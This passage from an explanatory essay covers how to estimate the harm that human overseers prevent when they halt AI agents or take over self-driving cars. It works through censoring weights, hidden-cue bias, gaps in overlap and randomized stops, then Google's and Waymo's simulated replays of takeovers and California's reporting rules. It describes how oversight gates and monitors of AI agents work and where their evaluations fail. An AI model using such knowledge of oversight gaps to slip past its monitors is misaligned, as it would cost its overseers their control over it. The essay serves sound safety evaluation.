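where cᵢ is 1 if the run continued and 0 if the overseer stopped it. Suppose the model wrongly predicts a 40 percent harm rate for deletions. Over all 1,000 states it predicts 250 harms. But among the 20 deletions that ran there were 12 harms, where the model predicted 8. The excess of 4, multiplied by the weight of 25, adds 100. The total is 350, and subtracting the 20 harms that occurred gives 330 again. If instead the model is right and the stopping probabilities are wrong, the prediction errors average out to zero, and it doesn't matter what weights multiply them. Either ingredient can therefore be wrong as long as the other is right. The same construction can correct a simulator's errors.

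For runs with many checkpoints, Jiang and Li apply the correction at every step, working backwards from the end. For an overseen agent, their formula becomes

Dₜ = m(xₜ) + cₜ/(1 − eₜ) · (yₜ + Dₜ₊₁ − m(xₜ)),

where yₜ is the harm at step t and m(xₜ) is the predicted harm from that step onward. When the overseer stops a run, cₜ is 0 and the model's prediction takes the place of everything that would have followed. A good model reduces the variance, but even a perfect one can't remove the part that comes from chance in the environment.

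### Tests on language-model agents

Liu and colleagues tested these estimators on four agent benchmarks, which include online shopping and household tasks in a text-based simulation. They made worse versions of each agent by replacing some of its actions with random ones, then checked whether each estimator could rank the versions correctly using only another model's logs. They measured this by rank correlation, which ranges from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. Importance sampling averaged −0.61 and the doubly robust estimator −0.15. Weighted importance sampling reached 0.48, though they attribute its good results to ties created by numerical underflow. Their own method, a world model trained on the logged runs, averaged 0.82.

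Most of these correlations were calculated from only five versions of an agent, so each is imprecise. Prevented harm is also an amount, so a correct ranking isn't enough to estimate it. Importance sampling did poorly when comparing different models, because their probabilities don't cancel. Those results would matter to a company that wanted to use last year's halted runs to predict how this year's model would behave unsupervised.

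*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) studies the related problem of estimating how good a new model's answers are from people's ratings of an old model's answers. In a simulated example with 1,000 rated answers, most of the probability ratios were so close to zero that the doubly robust correction had almost no effect. Xiang and colleagues instead give more weight to rated answers that are similar in meaning to the new model's answers, which reduced the errors. Applying this method to agents would be risky. Liu and colleagues note that two observations that differ only by a negation can be close in meaning yet lead to entirely different developments. Similarly, a command to delete a staging database looks much like a command to delete the live one.

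*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) uses logs from a pilot study in which seven students talked to a health-coaching agent and rated 280 of its responses. Ozolcer and Bae estimated the probability of each logged choice of tool and style, and compared policies such as always or never using a tool. Always using a tool scored best on their main measure, at 0.304 against 0.044 for never using one, but the 95 percent intervals overlapped. Despite its higher average, that policy appeared to do worse for users with low health literacy and high confidence in themselves. Ozolcer and Bae treated each turn separately and don't claim to have estimated the value of a policy over a whole conversation. Estimating effects over many steps is the harder part of evaluating a halted agent, because its harm may come long after the point where it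 was stopped.

### Interruption as censoring

Medical statisticians call a record censored when follow-up stops before the outcome is known. Random censoring is harmless, but censoring is informative when the patients who drop out have different prospects from those who stay. An overseer who stops the AI runs that look dangerous is censoring them informatively.

Investigators in clinical trials face a question much like the one about overseers: patients often switch to another treatment partway through, and the investigators want to know what would have happened without the switch. They cut each record at the switch and give more weight to similar patients who didn't switch. In *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands*, Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues (2025) write the weight as the product of 1/(1 − probability of the event) over the visits so far.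 This is the formula for the unstopped run with "switch" in place of "stop". In their illustration, an event of this kind removes half of the 480 control patients still under observation in the second month. Of the 240 who remain, 60 have the outcome. Giving each remaining patient a weight of 2 yields 120 outcomes among 480 patients, the number that would have occurred without the event.

Large weights make estimates unstable, so analysts often shrink them. In an illustration by Xuan and colleagues, the shrunken (or "stabilised") weights give the second month too little influence, and an analysis that wrongly assumes a constant treatment effect then exaggerates the benefit. It estimates the ratio of event rates between the two groups as 0.608, when the correct average is 0.646. In agent logs, earlier halts leave fewer runs at the late steps. If harm tends to come late, shrinking the weights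 there would make the agent look safer than it is.

The amount of censoring the method can tolerate depends on the data. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* (2026) combines censoring weights with off-policy evaluation and tests this in simulations that cut off 10 to 50 percent of the outcomes. In the example with 1,000 risky states, overseers cut off 90 percent, which is above that range.

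### Cues that are missing from the log

All these estimates assume that the log contains everything that influenced both the overseer's decision and the outcome. Xuan and colleagues stress that no statistical test can check this, because the data contain nothing about unrecorded factors.

Suppose the overseers knew that in 400 of the 1,000 states that look alike in the log, the agent was connected to a live system. They stopped 390 of these runs and let 10 continue, of which 8 ended in harm. Of the other 600, they stopped 510 and let 90 continue, of which 12 ended in harm. The log still shows 900 stops and 20 harms among 100 unstopped runs, so the estimate is still 180, with an interval of 120 to 260. At each group's harm rate, however, the 390 stops on live systems prevented 312 harms and the other 510 prevented 68. The true number is 380, more than twice the estimate and well above the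 interval. A larger log would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

The bias can also go the other way. If overseers stop agents for doing something unfamiliar but miss destructive routine commands, the unstopped runs will be worse than average, and the estimate will overstate the harm the overseers prevented.

Economists call this the selective labels problem. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) discusses judges who decide which defendants to release before trial. How a defendant would behave if released is known only for those the judge released, and the judge probably used information that isn't in the file.

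When decisions are repeated, even a weak hidden cue can badly distort an estimate. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a toy model that is easy to adapt to overseers. Whatever anyone does, half of all runs will end in harm and half will be harmless. The overseer has a faint sense of which is which, so at each checkpoint the odds of letting a harmless run continue are twice the odds for a harmful one. After 17 checkpoints, harmless runs outnumber harmful ones by 2^(17/2), or about 362 to 1, among the runs that were never stopped. The analyst gives all these runs the same weight, and so would conclude that the system does harm in 0.3 percent of runs, when the true figure is 50 percent.

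Namkoong and colleagues get useful results only by assuming that the hidden cue affects a single decision. This is plausible in their main example, sepsis treatment, where a patient's first dose of antibiotics may depend on unrecorded illnesses but later treatment follows a protocol. It is less plausible for a person watching an agent, because the person knows throughout the run that the database is live. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) finds that off-policy evaluation is much harder when hidden factors persist over time, and that existing techniques give extremely conservative bounds in that case.

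### Situations that are always interrupted

Overlap here means that overseers let at least some runs continue in every kind of situation. If they always stop runs in a certain kind of situation, eₜ is 1 and the weight 1/(1 − eₜ) is infinite. Xuan and colleagues distinguish gaps in overlap that arise by chance in a small sample from structural gaps, where some patients are certain to be censored. More data can fill only the chance gaps.

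Competent oversight leaves structural gaps in the log where the potential harm is greatest, so the log is most informative about borderline cases, where an interruption matters least. A sensible overseer always stops an agent from wiping a customer database, so the log doesn't show what happens when such a command runs. An automatic filter with a fixed threshold produces the same gap because it stops every command above the threshold.

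Without overlap, the analyst can still calculate worst-case bounds, an approach that goes back to the economist Charles Manski. Suppose 300 of the 900 stopped states belonged to a kind that overseers never let run, and the log is complete for the rest. Applying the 20 percent harm rate to the other 600 stopped states gives 120 prevented harms. The 300 could have produced anything from 0 to 300 harms, so the total is between 120 and 420. This range doesn't include sampling error, and logging more runs in the same proportions wouldn't narrow it as a share of stopped states. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) narrows such bounds by assuming that similar situations have similar outcomes. This assumption is reasonable if the forbidden cases are slightly riskier versions of permitted ones, but not if they were forbidden for being different in kind.

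Zhao and colleagues compared worst-case bounds on harm with measured rates. They logged 7,200 runs of an agent in a sandbox, an isolated test computer, without blocking any commands. They wanted to know how often harm would occur if a gate refused risky commands and let the agent try something else. Because the log contained no refusals, they could only bound the rate, at 24.4 to 34.5 percent for one gate and 10.0 to 45.1 percent for another. When they ran the gates live, the harm rates were 28.8 and 16.5 percent. Both rates fell within the bounds, but both ranges also included the declared limit of 25 percent, so the bounds couldn't show whether harm would stay below it. Restarting the blocked runs from saved states gave estimates of 27.9 and 15.8 percent, which correctly placed the first gate above the limit and the second below it.

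A log of unstopped runs is much better suited to studying a gate that ends the run. The gate would prevent whatever harm occurred after the point where it would have acted, and the analyst can read this from the log if it records the timing. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, they used a log of the harm at each step to certify that at most 6.4 percent of runs would still end in harm under such a gate. Without the timing, they could only certify an upper limit of 15.9 percent. They advise logging under the most permissive gate that is safe and evaluating stricter ones from that log. Estimating prevented harm from an active overseer's records is harder because the analyst must use runs logged under a strict gate to infer what would happen under a more permissive one.

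### How strong a hidden cue would have to be

An analyst can assume a limit on how much hidden cues matter, a middle course between assuming that none exist and allowing any conceivable one. Namkoong and colleagues, following the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, express this limit as a number Γ. The odds that the overseer stops one state are at most Γ times the odds for any other state that looks the same in the log. With a single decision, this implies that the odds of harm among the stopped states are within a factor of Γ of the odds among the unstopped states, which are 20 to 80 in the example.

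| Largest allowed Γ | Harm rate among the 900 stopped states | Prevented harms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden cues) | 20% | 180 |
| 2 | 11–33% | 100–300 |
| 3 | 8–43% | 69–386 |
| 7 | 3–64% | 31–573 |
| no limit | 0–100% | 0–900 |

These ranges also leave out sampling error. In the version where the overseers knew which systems were live, the odds of a stop were 39 to 1 for live systems and about 5.7 to 1 for the others, so Γ was almost 7. An analyst who assumed Γ was at most 2 would have calculated a range that excluded the true figure of 380.

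The table also shows the Γ at which a given conclusion fails. The claim that overseers prevented at least 100 harms holds for any hidden cue up to Γ = 2. In a sepsis simulation with a true Γ of 5, Namkoong and colleagues could still tell which of two treatment policies was better up to a Γ of 5.6, while a cruder method could no longer do so at 1.75. Γ can't be determined from the data, so Namkoong and colleagues suggest asking the people who make the decisions. Overseers could also write down what they noticed each time they stop a run, which would put some of the hidden cues in the log.

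### Letting chance decide

A developer can restore overlap by randomizing. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) did this in *Knowing When to Intervene* with agents in a simulated online shop. Each time the agent proposed a tool call, a virtual coin toss determined whether the call went ahead directly or a stronger model reviewed it first. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it or ask the customer for more information. Because the toss did not depend on the situation, no hidden cue could influence which calls went to review.

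Sawarni and colleagues used 2,280 randomized runs to estimate how much nine review policies would raise the success rate compared with no review. One policy, for example, reviewed only requests for order details. They then ran each policy 456 times. Both methods showed a gain for all nine policies, and for eight of them the directly measured gain lay within the interval estimated from the randomized runs. This is good evidence that randomized runs can be used to estimate the effects of policies nobody has run. However, the study measured task success rather than harm, and it tested small models on an established benchmark.

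The long product of weights causes problems even here. If a coin toss decides whether each tool call is reviewed, only one in 131,072 runs with 17 calls would go through without a review. Sawarni and colleagues therefore estimated what happens without any reviews by using a statistical model in addition to weighting. The model describes how the effect of a review depends on the run so far, and their intervals for these estimates are valid only if it is right.

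For halted runs, randomizing only the stops an overseer requests is more efficient. The system records each request, then lets a small, random share of the runs continue. Because the random choice comes after the request, the overseer's private knowledge can't affect it. In the example with live systems, ignoring 5 percent of the 900 stop requests would let 45 runs continue. At the true rate, 19 of them would end in harm. The estimate for the other 855 would then be 361 prevented harms, with an interval of 248 to 485, which excludes the misleading figure of 180.

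But those 19 harms would all have been avoidable. Zhao and colleagues raise the same objection to live trials in general, because they expose users to the risk being assessed. Customers whose data the agent deletes have not agreed to take part in a randomized trial, and randomly ignoring a safety operator's takeover on a public road would be indefensible. The method is defensible where the damage is small and reversible and falls on people who have consented, such as a developer's own staff working on backed-up files.

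A milder version delays the stop by a random zero, one or two steps and logs what happens in between. During the delay, the system can allow steps that only read files and block any that delete or send something. But a two-step delay provides no evidence about harm that would have come an hour later, and blocking the dangerous steps prevents the outcomes of most interest from being observed.

Omitting stops only in low-stakes work restores overlap only for that work, and the harm rate there can't be used to estimate the rate among stops that protect a production database. A sandbox lets the developer include dangerous commands as well, provided the agent behaves as it would outside. It also allows several continuations from each stop, which a single live run can't provide. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) shows why several continuations are needed. It reports an experiment that branched the environment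 at each checkpoint, forced every permitted intervention and scored what followed. Over three repetitions of the whole procedure, the best choice changed at 345 of 725 checkpoints.

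## Replayed takeovers in Google's and Waymo's records

Developers of self-driving cars can't randomly ignore takeovers on public roads, so they use simulation to estimate what the takeovers achieve. Google's self-driving project evaluated its own cars this way and published counts of simulated contacts for the 14 months to November 2015. Its successor, Waymo, did the same for 2019.

### Google's first count

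In its December 2015 report to the California DMV, Google listed 341 disengagements in 424,331 miles of automated driving on the state's public roads. In 272 of them, the software detected a fault and alerted the operator to take control immediately. In the other 69, the operator took over for safety reasons. *Humans Saved Google's Self-Driving Cars From 13 Accidents* (Korosec, 2016) explains that Google replayed those 69 in its simulator and found that 13 would have ended in contact with another object. Google's software would have been at fault in 10 of the 13, and reckless behavior by other drivers would have caused the other three. Two of the 13 simulated contacts were with traffic cones.

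The remaining 56 takeovers produced no simulated contact. They weren't necessarily mistakes, because an operator has to act before the outcome is certain. If an operator takes over whenever the chance of a collision reaches one in five, most of those takeovers will prove unnecessary, and 13 out of 69 is close to one in five.

Korosec noted that Google's cars had been in 17 accidents and that Google was never at fault. If the simulations were right, the operators deserve part of the credit for this record, since the same software would have caused ten more contacts without them.

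Press reports disagreed about which takeovers the 13 contacts came from. Ramsey, in *Alphabet Inc.'s Google Reports 13 Near-Miss Incidents With Self-Driving Cars*, attributed them to the 272 detected faults, which would mean that about 5 percent of those handovers prevented a contact. Robohub's *Google's detailed intervention rates reveal the real unsolved problem of robocars* (2016), like Korosec, attributed them to the 69 safety takeovers, which makes the share 19 percent.

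Google gave no simulated outcome for the 272 detected faults, which are harder to replay than an operator's decision to brake. According to the next year's report (Waymo, 2016), the usual triggers were a communication failure between the main and backup systems (a broken wire, for example), odd readings from the sensors that track the car's acceleration and position, and irregularities in the monitoring of steering and brakes. A simulator that runs the driving software can show how that software would have steered, but to replay a car with a broken wire, someone must also model the fault and what the car does when no human responds. The 13 contacts therefore cover only the takeovers that operators began themselves, and the total harm humans prevented may have been larger.

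The report left out most disengagements. Waymo said there were "many thousands" of routine ones a year, including takeovers for a smoother ride or better traffic flow. The DMV had chosen its definition to exclude these, explaining when it adopted the rule that manufacturers should not have to report "each common or routine disengagement". This is further evidence against the department's later statement that the old rule covered every deactivation.

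Chris Urmson, who directed the project, wrote that eight of the 13 contacts occurred in about 53,000 miles at the end of 2014 and five in about 370,000 miles in 2015. The rate fell from about one per 6,600 miles to one per 74,000. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain this, although with so few events the true improvement could be anywhere from about threefold to fortyfold. Better software is the obvious explanation, but easier routes would have had the same effect. Urmson expected the number of such incidents to rise at times, as Google took the cars into denser traffic, bad weather or darkness.

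### No count for 2016

The next report covered December 2015 to November 2016, when Waymo's cars drove 635,868 miles in California with 124 reportable disengagements. The company again described how it replayed operators' takeovers, but it didn't state how many of the replays ended in contact. The previous report had given that number as 13.

The figures it did publish can't replace that count. Waymo's *Accelerating Pace of Learning* (2017) reported that "safety-related disengages" had fallen from 0.8 to 0.2 per thousand miles. Nearly all of the drop came from detected faults, which fell from 0.64 to 0.07. The rate of takeovers that operators began for safety reasons fell only from 0.16 to 0.13, and the number of these takeovers rose from 69 to about 80 because the cars drove farther.

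We can only guess how many contacts those 80 takeovers prevented. If 19 percent of them prevented one, as in the first report, the total is about 15. If contacts per mile stayed at the 2015 level, it is about 9. If the software kept improving as fast as it had the year before, the total could be close to zero.

The 2016 report describes a more informative kind of replay. According to Waymo, the simulator could create thousands of variations on each takeover, in which the car and other road users moved at slightly different times, speeds and angles. The share of variations that end in contact would be a rough probability of harm for each takeover, if the variations are realistic and weighted by likelihood. A takeover that prevents contact in 5 percent of the variations has some value, but a single replay would most likely show none.

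### How Waymo replayed the 2019 takeovers

Waymo explained its procedure in much more detail in the 2020 paper by Schwall and colleagues. In the first run, everyone else on the road follows their recorded path. If the simulated car never overlaps with any of those paths, the replay ends and Waymo counts the takeover as having prevented no contact.

If there is an overlap, Waymo uses models of how road users respond when something violates their expectations. For example, when a driver expects the car ahead to keep moving and it brakes instead, the driver brakes or swerves after a response time. Waymo calibrated the models on data from real collisions and near-collisions. It uses different models for heavy trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, and for different kinds of surprise, such as a car braking ahead or one emerging from behind an obstacle.

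In the example of the car slowing for a pedestrian, the result depends on how quickly the modeled driver behind it responds. If both cars brake equally hard to a stop, the gap between them shrinks by the distance the second car covers before its driver reacts. At 30 miles per hour, that is about 13 meters for a response time of 1 second and 16 meters for 1.2 seconds. A driver 15 meters behind would stop in time after a 1-second response but not after a 1.2-second one.

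One of the simulated contacts in Waymo's results is similar. The car braked almost to a stop during a left turn, and the vehicle behind was too close and too fast for its driver to avoid hitting it. The modeled impact speed was 16 miles per hour.

The procedure applies the road-user model only after an overlap. It can therefore remove a contact that appeared only because a recorded driver failed to react, but, as Schwall and colleagues describe it, it has no step for adding a contact that is missing because a recorded driver reacted to the operator. Suppose an operator takes over and sounds the horn, and a driver backing out of a driveway stops. The simulated car doesn't sound its horn, but the recorded driver stops anyway, so no overlap occurs and the takeover appears unnecessary.

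If the simulation still shows contact after the modeled response, Waymo grades its severity from S0 (no injury expected) to S3 (possible critical injuries). The grades come from ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. S1 means at least a 10 percent probability of a minor injury or worse. Waymo estimates the injury risk from how abruptly each vehicle's speed changes in the impact and from the direction of the force. It also divides S1 by whether any vehicle's airbag would deploy. In a simulated crash, the threshold for a frontal airbag is a change in speed of about 10 miles per hour.

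### Results for 6.1 million miles

The data cover 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with operators in the Phoenix area in 2019, plus 65,000 miles without an operator between January 2019 and September 2020. The cars were in 20 real contacts, and the replays added 27 simulated ones. Two of the real contacts would have been more severe without a takeover, and Waymo counted them as simulated, so the published totals are 18 real and 29 simulated contacts.

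| Severity | Real contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| S0, no injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| S1, no airbag deployment | 1 | 8 |
| S1, airbag deployment | 3 | 5 |
| S2 or S3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

The original figures are more useful than the published ones for estimating prevented harm. According to the replays, the operators prevented 27 contacts and made two others milder. That is one prevented contact per 226,000 miles, compared with one per 33,000 miles in Google's first report. The two rates don't measure progress reliably, because the cars, city, traffic and probably the simulator were different. The later count also includes trivial events, such as a pedestrian walking into the side of a stopped car.

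The share of takeovers that prevented a contact is even harder to compare. It was 19 percent in the first report and less than 0.1 percent in 2019, mainly because the 2019 figure includes every switch-off of the automated mode. Since there were 27 simulated contacts in 2019, Waymo's operators and software must have switched off the automation more than 27,000 times, or at least once every 226 miles on average. A company can raise or lower this share by changing what it calls a disengagement. Contacts per mile don't depend on that definition, as long as the company replays every takeover that might have prevented a contact.

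How much the operators helped depended heavily on the type of collision. Fourteen of the 18 real contacts were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the Waymo car, often while it was stationary, and an operator can do little about those. Of the collisions between crossing or turning vehicles, 14 were simulated and only one was real. In these cases an attentive person could usually see the danger coming and react.

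In ten of those 14 simulated collisions, another driver failed to give way to the Waymo car as it drove straight ahead. In the worst of them, the other vehicle turned left across the car's path. The simulated car braked and lost 12 miles per hour before the impact, whose severity was close to the boundary between S1 and S2. In another, a tractor-trailer ran a stop sign, and the car slowed from 44 to 31 miles per hour before the collision. In the remaining four, the car was slowing to turn right with its signal on when a driver behind tried to pass it on the right. The operator took over each time, and in each simulation the car turned into the other vehicle's path. Those four are probably the most valuable entries in the data for engineers looking for faults to repair, because they point to one recurring problem.

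Schwall and colleagues emphasize that nearly all the contacts involved a mistake or a traffic violation by someone else. Fault matters for legal liability and public trust, but not for prevented harm, because a crash hurts people just as much when another driver causes it. The operators' success suggests that an attentive person could avoid these crashes, though ordinary drivers might not have done as well. Waymo picks its operators for their good driving records, trains them in defensive driving and monitors them for drowsiness, and their only task is to watch. A company with less attentive operators would have prevented less harm with the same car.

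### A driver on the wrong side of the road

Late one night, a Waymo car encountered an oncoming vehicle in its lane. The operator took over, and the vehicles did not collide. In the replay, the automated car detected the other vehicle, braked fully and stopped in its lane. The other vehicle then hit it at 29 miles per hour, hard enough that Waymo would expect an airbag to deploy.

Schwall and colleagues judged from the circumstances that this driver was badly impaired or exhausted, so they did not model a reaction and let the vehicle continue along its recorded path. This is plausible, since someone who drives on the wrong side of the road at night has already missed several cues. But the recording is only weak evidence of what the driver would have done. The Waymo car was no longer in the way when the other vehicle reached that spot, so the driver never had to respond to a car standing directly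 ahead.

A small reaction by the other driver would have changed the result. If the two vehicles weigh the same and stay together after the impact, each changes speed by about half of 29 miles per hour, or 14.5. To keep that change below the 10-mile-per-hour threshold for an airbag, the other driver would have had to slow to just under 20, which takes a little over half a second of hard braking. A swerve might have avoided the collision altogether, leaving 26 prevented contacts instead of 27.

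The assumption is cautious when the result is used to forecast how the car would do alone, because it counts a crash that might not have happened, but in an estimate of what the operators achieved, it credits them with preventing that crash. It would be fairer to weight the crash by its probability. If the other driver had a 70 percent chance of continuing without reacting, for instance, the takeover would count as 0.7 of a prevented collision of this severity, plus something for milder ones.

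Another simulated contact began when a driver swerved in front of the Waymo car and braked hard for no visible reason, apparently to provoke it. In the simulation, the automated car braked fully but still touched the other vehicle, at a relative speed of 1 mile per hour. Almost any change in the assumptions would have turned this contact into a near miss. It adds very little to the total harm, but an analyst who only counts contacts would give it the same weight as the wrong-way crash.

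### Errors in both directions

Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that the replays can be wrong in either direction. Some simulated contacts might not have happened, because the other person would have reacted better than the model. Some takeovers with a harmless replay might have prevented a crash, for example if the other driver had been looking away.

Replays wrongly judged harmless could far outnumber false contacts. At most 27 contacts can be false, but there are more than 27,000 harmless replays, and if one in a thousand of those is wrong, the operators prevented twice as many contacts as Waymo counted. Most of those takeovers were surely routine, with no other road user nearby, so the real error rate may be far lower. But Waymo can't show this by examining only the replays that ended in contact. A better check would be to take a random sample of the harmless replays and rerun each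 one many times with slower and less attentive road users.

Waymo gave road users one fixed response per situation for the sake of "transparency and simplicity". A fixed response is easier for outsiders to follow than a range of probabilities, but it treats every road user as equally alert. Collisions are rare and often begin with unusual behavior, so a typical response is least reliable in the cases that matter most. Simulator experiments suggest how much the choice of road-user model can change the results.

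The severity grades also leave out any impact after the first, although a car that is hit may go on to strike something else. According to crash databases, this omission is minor. In 99 percent of collisions between vehicles on comparable roads, and 95 percent of fatal ones, there is either no second impact or one no worse than the first.

A bigger problem is that the data contain no very severe crashes (S2 or S3), real or simulated, and 6.1 million miles is too short a distance to conclude much from their absence. A system that averaged one such crash every 2 million miles would still have a 5 percent chance of driving all 6.1 million miles without one. If a critical injury counts a hundred times as much as a scrape, one such crash would outweigh all 27 prevented contacts. The replays therefore give a reasonable idea of how many minor collisions the operators prevented, but very little idea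 of how much serious harm they prevented.

In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues put Waymo's automated driver in a human's place in simulations of 72 fatal crashes between human drivers and other road users in Chandler, Arizona. They measured how the system might have done better than those humans, rather than what it would have done without an operator's takeover, so their results do not estimate the harm that takeovers prevented.

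### Who chooses, runs and publishes the replays

Google and Waymo decided which takeovers to replay, built the simulator, wrote the model of other people's behavior, judged the outcomes and chose what to publish. At every step, a company that wants to remove its operators has a reason to prefer to find that no contact would have occurred.

Ramsey records that John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, welcomed Google's first report but told reporters that the company should also publish any video it had of the disengagements. Video would let others judge whether a situation looked dangerous and whether Google had described it fairly, but it would not settle what would have happened without the takeover, as the dispute over the Tesla and the reversing truck shows. To investigate that, an outsider would need the recorded data and a simulator.

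The wording of the reports is also a problem. *Autonomous vehicle reporting data is driving AV innovation right off the road*, an article by the law firm Fenwick, argues that the state gave so little guidance on how to describe disengagements that the data are misleading. In its 2016 report, for example, Waymo attributed 51 of the 124 disengagements to a "software discrepancy" and 30 to an "unwanted maneuver", categories it had devised itself. An unwanted maneuver could be a swerve towards a cyclist or an awkward lane change. Waymo had replayed the operators' takeovers and presumably knew which of them were dangerous, but readers can't tell from the report.

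The strongest argument for the developers is that a replay corrects a fault in the plain count of takeovers. Operators take over when they have doubts, and 4brad's *California publishes robocar "intervention" reports* observes that how much doubt it takes varies between drivers and between companies. Google told its operators to err on the side of caution. Government Technology's *Self-Driving Cars in California Handed Control to Human Drivers Thousands of Times* also reports that Google said it was trying to learn from disengagements rather than minimize them. This policy makes a company look worse in a ranking by takeovers but not in a ranking by simulated contacts, because an unnecessary takeover adds no simulated contact. 4brad notes that Google regarded only the simulated contacts as real incidents.

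Other companies' reports from the same period were no easier to interpret. Ramsey mentions that the car-parts suppliers Bosch and Delphi reported more frequent interventions than Google. Delphi gave causes such as faint lane markings, sunlight that blinded the cameras and construction zones. These causes help explain why a human stepped in, but not how many of the interventions prevented a collision.

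Waymo's 2020 paper answers some of the objections. It diagrams the eight most severe events, real or simulated, and all three that involved a pedestrian or cyclist. It states its assumption about the wrong-way driver, so readers can dispute it. Waymo also extended the period for driverless miles to September 2020 to include the only collision its cars had had without an operator. Schwall and colleagues invite other researchers to review the events and draw their own conclusions.

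That invitation has limits because the road-user models are proprietary. An outsider can question whether a tired driver would have swerved but can't rerun the case with a slower response. Waymo published only the events that its own method identified, so a reviewer can find false contacts but can't search the thousands of replays judged harmless for missed ones.

Two measures would make such results more credible without requiring a company to publish its software. The company could commit to a road-user model and severity rules before it sees the replays, so that it can't adjust them later to remove an embarrassing contact. It could also give an independent body a random sample of takeovers, including those it classed as harmless, to replay with a different model. If the two sets of results agreed, there would be much less reason to worry that the company's interest in the outcome had biased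 its own. Collisions in later driverless operation offer another, indirect check.

### What California now requires

The companies that tested cars in California wanted to end disengagement reporting. According to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the industry all opposed expanding it, saw no connection between the number of disengagements and safety, and preferred direct comparisons with human drivers. The department agreed and replaced the count with reports of takeovers after system failures.

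The California DMV's new rule, set out in its *Order to Adopt*, requires companies to report every such takeover "irrespective of the results of simulations that predict the likely outcomes". A company therefore can't leave out a failure just because its own replay ended harmlessly. The old rule left more room for this because it counted a takeover only if safety required it, and Waymo used its simulator to help judge which takeovers were significant for safety. Google's first report included 56 takeovers with harmless replays, so the company evidently didn't treat a harmless replay as a reason to leave a takeover out.

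Companies must file the reports monthly, with the time and place of each takeover and a description of its causes that a non-technical person can understand. The rule does not require the simulated outcome, and the state's standard report has no place for it, but a company may still calculate how many contacts its operators prevented.

The rule may also miss many of the takeovers that matter most. A broken sensor clearly counts as a system failure, but an operator who takes over to avoid a wrong-way driver while the system works as designed probably doesn't have to report it. The same may be true when another driver fails to give way. Those situations led to most of Waymo's severe simulated contacts in 2019. California may therefore collect mainly reports of the kind of takeover for which Google gave no simulated outcomes, and miss the kind that produced Google's 13 simulated contacts.

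Other parts of the new rules partly make up for this. Companies must report collisions, miles driven and cases in which a driverless car gets stuck in traffic. They must also report hard braking by the automated system on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. Hard braking is defined as braking at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second that slows the car by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 miles per hour). Companies must include the type of object that triggered the braking, its distance and how fast the car was approaching it. This gives the department a record of close calls that doesn't depend on an operator's judgment or on a simulator, though it leaves out those in which the operator acted before the system braked.

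After a system failure, the department can also demand technical data and camera footage from the 30 seconds before the failure. If the department had a simulator and access to the company's driving software, it could use these records to reconstruct the scene up to the takeover and start an independent replay. But a good replay also uses what happened afterwards, such as whether a car waiting in a side street pulled out. The rule doesn't mention footage from after the takeover, although the department can ask for other information relevant to the self-driving car's behavior.

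## Experiments on how faithful driving simulators are

Waymo's count of 27 prevented contacts depends on the accuracy of its simulator, which outsiders can't run. But they have tested other simulators, and the results show where a replay is most likely to go wrong.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. A simulator gives false confidence when it is easier than the real world and hides a failure, and it gives a false alarm when it shows a failure that would not have happened. Both errors are possible in Waymo's replays. The paper reviews 235 studies that measure or reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 reported more than one kind of measure, such as the quality of the sensor data together with safety outcomes. Even those 61 don't establish which differences change a test's result,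 so more realistic images may not improve the prediction of collisions.

### Sensing, motion and other people

If an operator brakes, the car's cameras never reach the places where the automated car would have gone. The simulator has to construct the view from there, including whatever a parked van was hiding. Small errors in that view matter because if the software detects a pedestrian half a second later than it would have in real images, a car at 30 miles per hour travels almost 7 meters farther before it brakes.

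The simulator also has to predict how the car itself moves. From the same speed, a car that brakes at 8 meters per second squared stops in 11.2 meters, and one that brakes at 7 needs 12.8. In *Simulator realism*, Urtasun (2025), who heads the self-driving truck developer Waabi, writes that simulators can also get delays in the onboard computer and gear shifts wrong. She warns that such errors compound over time. For example, a late detection leads to harder braking, which gives the driver behind less time to respond.

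Some experiments isolate sensing and motion by replacing simulated parts with real ones. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi (2025) tested two driving systems on a small physical vehicle and its digital copy. The tests used pure simulation, a real vehicle in a virtual environment, a mixture of real and virtual surroundings, and fully real driving. The first two setups simplified important aspects of sensing and motion, while the mixed setup made sensing more realistic without compromising safety or control. But tests around obstacles on an indoor course reveal little about how human drivers respond, which is the hardest part of a replay to get right.

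### Recorded paths and simulated drivers

Simulators usually handle other road users in one of three ways, which *Driving is a Game* (2025) compares. Under fixed playback, which Waymo uses for the first run of each replay, everyone follows their recorded path. A car-following model instead moves each vehicle along the middle of its lane and adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead. The third option is a neural network trained on recordings of human drivers, which can also change lanes or swerve. Each option can produce errors in both directions:

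| Other road users | Possible false contact | Possible missed contact |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed playback | A driver behind fails to brake for the simulated car | A driver who made way for the operator still makes way |
| Car-following model | A driver who would have swerved stays in the lane | A distracted driver brakes in time |
| Network trained on recordings | A driver makes a move the real one would not have made | A reckless driver behaves like a typical one |

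One way to check simulated drivers is to put them around a car that repeats what a human driver did. If they behave like the real drivers, the human's path should be about as safe as it was on the road. *nuPlan-R* (2025) reports such a test on a public collection of recorded drives. The human's path got a combined driving score of 76 out of 100 among car-following vehicles and 94 among vehicles driven by learned models. On harder scenes, the scores were 69 and 86. The car-following vehicles presumably got in the way because they left the real drivers' paths and couldn't steer around conflicts as the learned ones did.

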